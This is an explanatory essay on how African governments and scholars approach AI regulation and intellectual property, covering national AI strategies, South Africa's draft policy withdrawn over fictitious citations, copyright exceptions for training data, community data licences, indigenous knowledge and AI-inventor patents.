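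In July 2026, Strathmore University's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) examined that strategy and seven national ones in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property in Africa*. The study is not wholly independent of the 2023 book, because Rutenberg founded CIPIT and a grant for the book came through it. CIPIT chose national documents that deal with IP in some way, so the sample cannot show how common IP provisions are. The sample also leaves out Rwanda, Egypt and South Africa.

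Governments generally treat IP as a way to attract investment. Ghana plans to review its copyright and patent laws, and Zambia wants frameworks that protect AI innovations. Nigeria's draft lists existing statutes that apply to algorithms and AI models. Côte d'Ivoire and Lesotho go further and propose to update their laws to cover AI-generated works. But CIPIT found that none of the documents settles whether copyright protects such works, whether an AI-generated invention can be patented, or whether developers need a licence for the material they train their models on.

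As a member of OAPI, Côte d'Ivoire cannot easily create its own rules on AI-generated works without the other members, an obstacle that CIPIT does not discuss. A country that is free to write its own rules may still reject the priorities of Ncube and colleagues. The government of Mauritius, for example, wants IP in AI products to remain entirely with the private developer, even when the state has supported the work. This policy may attract companies, but it gives less weight to access than Ncube and colleagues recommend.

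Kenya's strategy for 2025 to 2030 is the most concrete on reform. The government accepts that its existing laws are insufficient for AI and has made reviewing them, including IP and employment law, a flagship project. It will measure progress in research and innovation partly by counting the patents, trade marks and copyrights registered for AI. This measure repeats a fault that Ncube found in innovation statistics generally. A farmers' cooperative that shares a useful tool without registering anything would add nothing to the count. CIPIT also points out that Kenya's IP office has issued no guidance on AI, which leaves innovators unsure of their rights.

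CIPIT still thinks these documents matter as soft law, meaning instruments that guide behaviour without binding anyone. A strategy can put a subject on the legislative agenda, give institutions a reason to coordinate, and announce a government's position before parliament acts. The best precedent is a non-binding model law on access to information that the African Commission adopted in 2013, which several later national statutes drew on. CIPIT concedes that governments can easily drop a non-binding strategy once political attention moves on. Kenya's planned review will be a useful test, because it should eventually be clear whether it has led to amended statutes.

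### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa made the choice that Ncube and colleagues had left open. The government preferred sector rules under several existing regulators to a single AI regulator, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). It published the draft policy on 10 April 2026 for two months of public comment. The draft's five pillars included cultural preservation and human-centred deployment. The communications department called the draft a "work-in-progress" that would need extensive consultation, in a passage quoted in UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026).

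The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April because its reference list contained fictitious sources, which the news outlet News24 had discovered. At least 10 per cent of the academic references did not exist, according to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026). Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reports the official view that AI had most plausibly generated the citations. In *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), the government news agency SAnews quotes Malatsi as saying that the lapse had compromised the draft's "integrity and credibility." He later told a parliamentary committee that his department's internal checks had missed the problem.

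The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, and a Government Gazette notice dated 12 June formalised it. Malatsi appointed a panel of seven independent experts to review the text and replace the flawed citations. In May, officials expected to send a new version to cabinet by November and publish it for comment in January 2027, TechCentral reported. By late October, the cabinet date had slipped to March 2027, with public comment to follow (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). According to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026), the officials redrafting the policy told a parliamentary committee in November that they had no mandate to brief it. The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, so the choice between sector and general rules may be open again.

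The episode exposes a practical weakness in home-grown regulation, though it doesn't show that the idea is a mistake or that sector rules were wrong for South Africa. A government that copies a foreign law can also borrow the research behind it, but one that writes its own has to find out how AI affects its own people, which it can't do from invented sources. The episode also supports the co-authors' demand for an open process. Outsiders found the false references within about two weeks of publication, after the department and the cabinet had both let them through. Officials are giving up some of the protection of outside scrutiny by keeping MPs uninformed about the new draft.

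### Olorunju's case for binding rules

Nokuthula Olorunju, who received her doctorate in commercial law from the University of Cape Town in September 2026, wants South Africa to go further than a policy. Her thesis presents her own position, not Ncube's. According to ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026), she proposes enforceable rules based on the country's constitution and an oversight body of experts from different fields.

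Olorunju and the four co-authors agree on a good deal. She finds no perfect model for regulating AI, advises countries to start with a framework they can realistically implement, and regards fragmentation as a central problem. But while the co-authors worry about gaps in the law, she is equally worried about overlapping institutions. In her newspaper article *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation* (2026), she writes that the country "is not lacking in laws. It lacks uniformity and coherence." Several bodies claim authority over the same areas, and companies can exploit the confusion.

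She disagrees mainly with voluntary principles. She argues that organisations that regulate themselves can choose the principles that best fit what they already do. The imaginary lender might publicly promise transparency but never test its system for bias against women. A woman whose application the system unfairly rejected could complain under a charter like Egypt's that the lender had ignored good practice, whereas Olorunju's approach should give her a legal rule to rely on and a body responsible for enforcing it.

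South Africa's constitution also provides a ranking of aims, which the 2023 chapter lacks. The constitution is the country's supreme law, so a measure that promotes innovation must still respect the rights in it. Agenda 2063 can't provide such a ranking, because a government may pursue its goals in many different ways. A constitution helps less in countries where courts are weak or governments ignore it, and Olorunju makes her case only for South Africa.

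Enforcement is the harder part of her proposal. When asked which existing constitutional institutions could help regulate AI, she answered "all of them," provided the state equips them properly and defines their roles. If lawmakers add a new oversight body before defining those roles, they will increase the overlap she wants to remove. South Africa would then have binding rules, but the rejected borrower might still not know where to complain.

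## Intellectual property rules for AI that serve development

Whether a country regulates AI through binding law or through policy, it has to settle who may use the material from which developers build AI systems. The priority that Ncube and colleagues give to access and use in chapter 16 of *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa* rests on this reasoning:

1. African countries need AI that suits local needs.
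2. Developers cannot build it without suitable data.
3. IP rights can block access to that data.
4. Where protection and access conflict, lawmakers should therefore put access and use first.

Their account of the role of IP relies on chapter 7, by Chijioke Okorie, a law scholar at the University of Pretoria. Okorie's *Beyond intellectual property protection* (2023) argues that the IP system not only offers protection but also sets the scope of each right, provides exceptions, and makes patent applicants disclose how their inventions work. She thinks these functions may do more for AI in Africa than new rights would.

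African languages provide good evidence for the first two steps. In *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, Okorie and Marivate (2024) report that many multilingual models are presented as supporting African languages but serve their speakers badly. Newer models may do better, but the problem stems from a shortage of data, and some languages with millions of speakers have little digital text.

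Copyright can make the shortage worse, as it did with JW300, a collection of religious texts in 343 languages taken from material owned by the Jehovah's Witnesses. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, used it to build 45 translation models covering 32 African languages. Okorie (2025) recounts in *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation* that the Jehovah's Witnesses refused to license the collection, so the researchers had to stop using it.

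A copyright exception does not solve several other problems, though. Nobody has recorded much of the speech that developers need, privacy law restricts some of the recordings that exist, and public bodies often publish documents as PDFs, which computers read less easily than plain text.

The last step also goes beyond the evidence. Ncube and colleagues cite the need for datasets to justify prioritising access to AI technologies, but datasets and technologies are different things. A rule that lets researchers copy newspapers will not help a clinic obtain a diagnostic model that its developer keeps secret. Lawmakers would also need to know how much investment would fall if protection were weaker, and neither chapter estimates that.

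### "Robust" protection and flexible access

In chapter 16, Ncube and colleagues write that Africa needs "not only robust IP protections for enabling AI development" but also a flexible system for data access, curation and disclosure. They don't define "robust", and they base the recommendation on chapter 7, where Okorie doubted the need for protection. She concluded that countries should enable AI development "not necessarily with IPRs" (IP rights), but the editors cite her chapter in calling for more protection.

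The two demands are compatible if they apply to different things. Protection could cover what a developer sells, such as software and a brand, while exceptions cover the copying that training requires. A Ghanaian company with a translation app could then sue a rival that copied its code, but a newspaper could not stop a university from analysing its published articles. "Robust" would mean clear and enforceable, not necessarily broad. This reading fits Ncube's general view that states should tailor IP rules to their goals, although it isn't explicit in the chapter.

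The division is harder to maintain when one developer's product is another's training data. Suppose the Ghanaian company pays speakers of Twi to label thousands of recordings, and a university wants to train a model on them. The priority on access favours the university, but the company will not pay for more labelling if everyone can use the results immediately. The law could allow researchers to use the recordings immediately and require other companies to pay for them.

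### Training a model on a broadcaster's archive

A research group at the University of Pretoria spent several years seeking permission to use online news from the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC), the country's public broadcaster. The group wanted text, audio and video to train models that classify and translate news and recognise names and parts of speech. Public broadcasters are valuable sources because the law requires them to carry programmes in local languages.

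According to Okorie, the SABC became willing in 2023 to grant a free licence on the condition that it would own any translations made with the resulting tools and any annotated datasets that could be commercialised. The researchers, however, had planned to release their data and models for others to reuse. A former board member said the SABC's staff may have feared giving away future income, because the broadcaster earned about 80 per cent of its revenue commercially and received 3 per cent from the state.

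Copyright almost certainly protects the news, and training involves copying it, so the researchers need a licence unless an exception applies. South Africa's Copyright Act of 1978 and Nigeria's of 2022 both allow "fair dealing", the fair use of a work for purposes named in the statute, including research. Okorie argues that researchers at public institutions in both countries therefore need no copyright licence to train models on material held by public bodies.

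If she is right, neither the SABC nor Nigeria's public broadcasters can use copyright to demand the group's datasets. Otherwise, the researchers must accept the terms, drop the project or risk a lawsuit. Research ICT Africa's *Clarifying copyright to enable AI research in Africa* warns that such legal uncertainty will hamper AI development on the continent. Even a researcher with a good case may give up if the university's lawyers are cautious.

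Okorie's argument concerns public research institutions, so a start-up that wanted to sell a transcription service would have a weaker claim. An exception also permits copying, but does not oblige the SABC to hand over tapes it has never put online. Oriakhogba, who co-wrote chapter 16, has proposed going further, with a "right to research" that researchers, libraries and archives could enforce. Neither idea comes from Ncube, and she did not discuss AI when she proposed her own text and data mining exception.

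South Africa's Copyright Amendment Bill would replace fair dealing with "fair use", under which a court can approve purposes that the statute does not list. Parliament had passed the bill, but it was still before the Constitutional Court when Okorie's article appeared in September 2025. Fair use would give start-ups more grounds to argue that their use is lawful, though they might not know whether it was until a court decided. An express exception for text and data mining, which the European Union adopted in 2019, would be more predictable.

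In *Blind SA*, a 2022 case that did not concern AI, the Constitutional Court found copyright law unconstitutional because it did not let people with visual disabilities make accessible copies of books. The court wrote the missing exception into the Act itself. Okorie's chapter treats the judgment as a model for dealing with barriers to data. But the court was remedying discrimination against people with disabilities, so AI researchers would need a different constitutional argument.

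### Payment for artists

Writers and musicians can object that such exceptions let developers use their work without paying. The British government decided in 2023 not to widen its exception for text and data mining, largely because of fears that doing so would harm the creative industries. Okorie replies that there was no empirical evidence of such harm and that African countries need not follow Britain.

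Her reply works better for research than for commercial AI. A model that labels the verbs in isiZulu news doesn't draw listeners away from the newsreader, but one that generates songs may compete with the musicians whose recordings its developer copied. A lack of evidence of losses in 2023 does not rule out later losses. An exception that allowed such copying might also fail the TRIPS three-step test. A government could exempt research and require payment when a company sells a system that produces substitutes for the copied works.

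If free access to its archive deprived the SABC of income that it needs for programmes in African languages, researchers would eventually have less material to train models on. A state that wants free access may therefore have to fund the broadcaster better.

### Foreign firms and the Nwulite Obodo licence

Open data may also benefit foreign companies most, because they have more computers, engineers and capital. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, illustrate this with a fictional story based on conversations with African developers. Four friends and their collaborators create labelled data for 20 languages, and their funder releases it without restrictions. A global technology company uses the data to build a translation tool, then charges more for it than local schools and start-ups can afford.

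The story illustrates how the harm could happen, but not how often it does. Openness has also brought benefits. KenCorpus, an open collection of Kenyan language data, had more than 500,000 downloads by 2024, according to Okorie and Marivate. They too defend openness, but want communities to have a say in how others use their data.

In 2024 Okorie, Omino and other researchers developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence. It sets different conditions for users depending on where they are from, whereas most open licences set the same conditions for everyone. The table compares it with three licences from Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences.

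| Licence | A start-up in Nairobi | A large company in California |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | May do anything | May do anything |
| CC BY-SA | May sell products, but must credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms | Same conditions |
| CC BY-NC | May use the data non-commercially, with credit | Same conditions |
| Nwulite Obodo | Must share adaptations on the same terms; may sell products only outside Africa and other developing countries | Must also share adaptations, and give the community a benefit such as money, access to computers or joint work |

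The restriction on sales could hurt the people the licence is meant to help. It spares communities from paying for products made with their own data, but the Nairobi start-up could not sell a Swahili tool to Kenyan schools. A rule that allowed local sales at a fair price would suit the start-up better.

Enforcing the licence is also a problem because, as Okorie and Marivate point out, data is hard to track once a developer has used it for training. Copyright exceptions could also undermine the licence, because a company that may lawfully copy the data without permission need not accept its terms. Lawmakers who want both the licence and an exception could limit the exception to research and leave commercial users to negotiate. Even then, a foreign company might train its model in a country with a broader exception.

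CIPIT's *Rethinking Ownership, Authorship, and Value Creation in Intellectual Property Policy*, an April 2026 brief by Cynthia Nzuki, recommends licences of this type as a regulatory standard. It cites chapter 16 in support of balanced IP rules that use "limitations, exceptions and licensing mechanisms". Ncube and colleagues recommend the exceptions, but CIPIT added the emphasis on licensing. Omino works at CIPIT, so the brief is not an independent endorsement of her licence.

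After conversations with Okorie, Omino and Marivate, Creative Commons suggested that its community should be clearer about where its licences do not work. Creative Commons has less reason to favour a competitor, so its suggestion supports the criticism of uniform licences, though not necessarily the Nwulite Obodo alternative.

### Control over indigenous knowledge

Indigenous knowledge is the hardest case for a policy that puts access first. In chapter 9 of the AI book, Wairegi and Omino argue that a community's ownership of its knowledge should take precedence over collecting data for machine learning. They reject the idea that such knowledge is in the public domain just because no individual holds a copyright or patent in it.

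They have good reason to worry about exploitation. The University of California and a Japanese company obtained a patent on sweet proteins from West African berries that local people had long used, and offered those communities no compensation. A British company's 2006 application to register "Kikoy" as a trade mark for textiles failed. The word comes from the Swahili name for a cloth that East Africans have woven for decades. Neither case involved AI, but Wairegi and Omino fear that AI would make such knowledge easier to find and exploit.

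Some communities also restrict knowledge for reasons unrelated to money. Among the Mijikenda of Kenya, elders judge the conduct and motives of people who ask to learn healing practices. Payment would not make up for publishing that knowledge.

Refusing all use of AI would also have drawbacks. Communities lose knowledge when older people die without passing it on and young people move to the cities. Kenyan farmers have their own ways of predicting drought, which could improve climate models built mainly in the United States and Europe. Wairegi and Omino therefore support using AI under strict conditions. Developers would have to get informed consent, explain how they will use the data, leave ownership with the community, offer an accessible way to complain, and let the community withdraw its data.

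If a healer withdraws consent for the use of a recording, a developer can delete it from the dataset, but a model already trained on it may retain information from it. Consent before training therefore matters more than a right to object later. The IP Protocol's disclosure rule for traditional knowledge would only partly help, because a company can train a model without applying for any IP right.

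In chapter 16, Ncube and colleagues endorse community control alongside their priority for access. The two recommendations are compatible if the priority covers published works and public bodies' data but excludes knowledge that communities hold collectively. CIPIT's brief makes a similar distinction, calling for open and responsible access to African data but prior consent, compensation and continuing oversight for indigenous knowledge. Some collections will be hard to divide this way. The SABC's archive could contain a recording of a ceremony, and the broadcaster's copyright in the film would not show whether the community had agreed to its use in AI.

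### DABUS and patents without examination

In 2021 South Africa became the first country to grant a patent that names an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. CIPIT notes that most patent offices and courts elsewhere that have considered the question have refused to accept an AI inventor.

South Africa's patent office granted the DABUS patent without substantive examination, in which an expert checks whether an invention is new and not obvious. Like many African patent offices, it mainly checks whether the applicant has completed the forms and met the filing requirements. The grant is therefore not a considered ruling that a machine can invent.

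Scholars disagree about whether the law should allow an AI system to be named as an inventor. Okorie and Oriakhogba are among those who find that current statutes do not provide for an inventor that is neither a person nor a company. Others argue that lawmakers should not extend the statutes even if they could. Okorie also cites writers who argue that the law could recognise an AI system because it already lets a company own trade marks and count as the author of some works. The comparison shows that rights need not begin with a human being, but a company can own property and answer for it in court, and the AI system DABUS can do neither.

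Oriakhogba's view on DABUS does not establish Ncube's. In their 2020 chapter, a year before the DABUS patent was granted, Ncube and Rutenberg listed the exclusion of AI-generated inventions from patents among the questions lawmakers had to consider.

Accepting AI inventors and refusing them both have drawbacks for a country that wants access. If it accepts them without examining applications, owners of powerful systems could register large numbers of weak patents, and local companies would have to go to court to remove them. If it refuses, developers may keep their inventions secret or name an employee who contributed little. CIPIT recommends treating AI as a tool and assigning ownership and responsibility to people and institutions. That settles who is responsible, but a country would still need examiners to keep out weak patents. Okorie calls for African patent offices to introduce substantive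 examination, which would be useful whatever lawmakers decide about AI inventors.

### Know-how and cooperation between developing countries

A patent discloses how an invention worked when the applicant filed. Companies usually go on improving the invention and may keep the improvements secret. Okorie therefore favours "dynamic" disclosure, an idea from the American scholar Jeanne Fromer, under which patent holders would tell the patent office which inventions they or their licensees bring to market. Governments would learn more about how companies use AI, but inventors would have more paperwork.

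Nigeria similarly requires companies to submit agreements to acquire foreign technology to a government office for approval. But in 2018 an appeal court held that an unregistered agreement remains valid, and that the main penalty is losing access to official banking channels for payment. It also held that the office has no power over exports of technology. Okorie suggests extending the office's role to exports through a notification system with time limits, partly because some AI tools could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

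In 2025, Ncube, O. Kolawole and J. de Beer published a case study of the mRNA vaccine hub in South Africa, a programme meant to help poorer countries make such vaccines themselves. The study examines the challenges of using technology transfer to achieve fair vaccine production and access. It is not about AI, but it offers a useful comparison. Like a vaccine laboratory, a university that wants to build a language model needs skilled staff and working methods as well as legal permission, and copyright exceptions provide only the permission.

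Her recent work at WIPO deals more directly with AI. In October 2025 she moderated a panel on synthetic media that considered laws on privacy, image rights, consumer protection, unfair competition and fraud. These laws may help an actor whose voice has been cloned more than copyright does. As moderator, she did not necessarily share the positions discussed.

That November, she presented her own work at a WIPO meeting in Geneva on cooperation among developing countries in the creative economy. The chair's newsletter reports that she discussed AI-driven creativity, online infringement and how these countries could get a fair share of the value in global markets. She proposed that partners choose a creative sector, agree on the result they want, then bring in bodies such as WIPO, UNESCO and regional IP organisations. Applied to language data, that approach might strengthen communities' bargaining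 position, because a foreign company can easily ignore terms set by one village or research group but would find it harder to do so if several countries insisted on the same terms.
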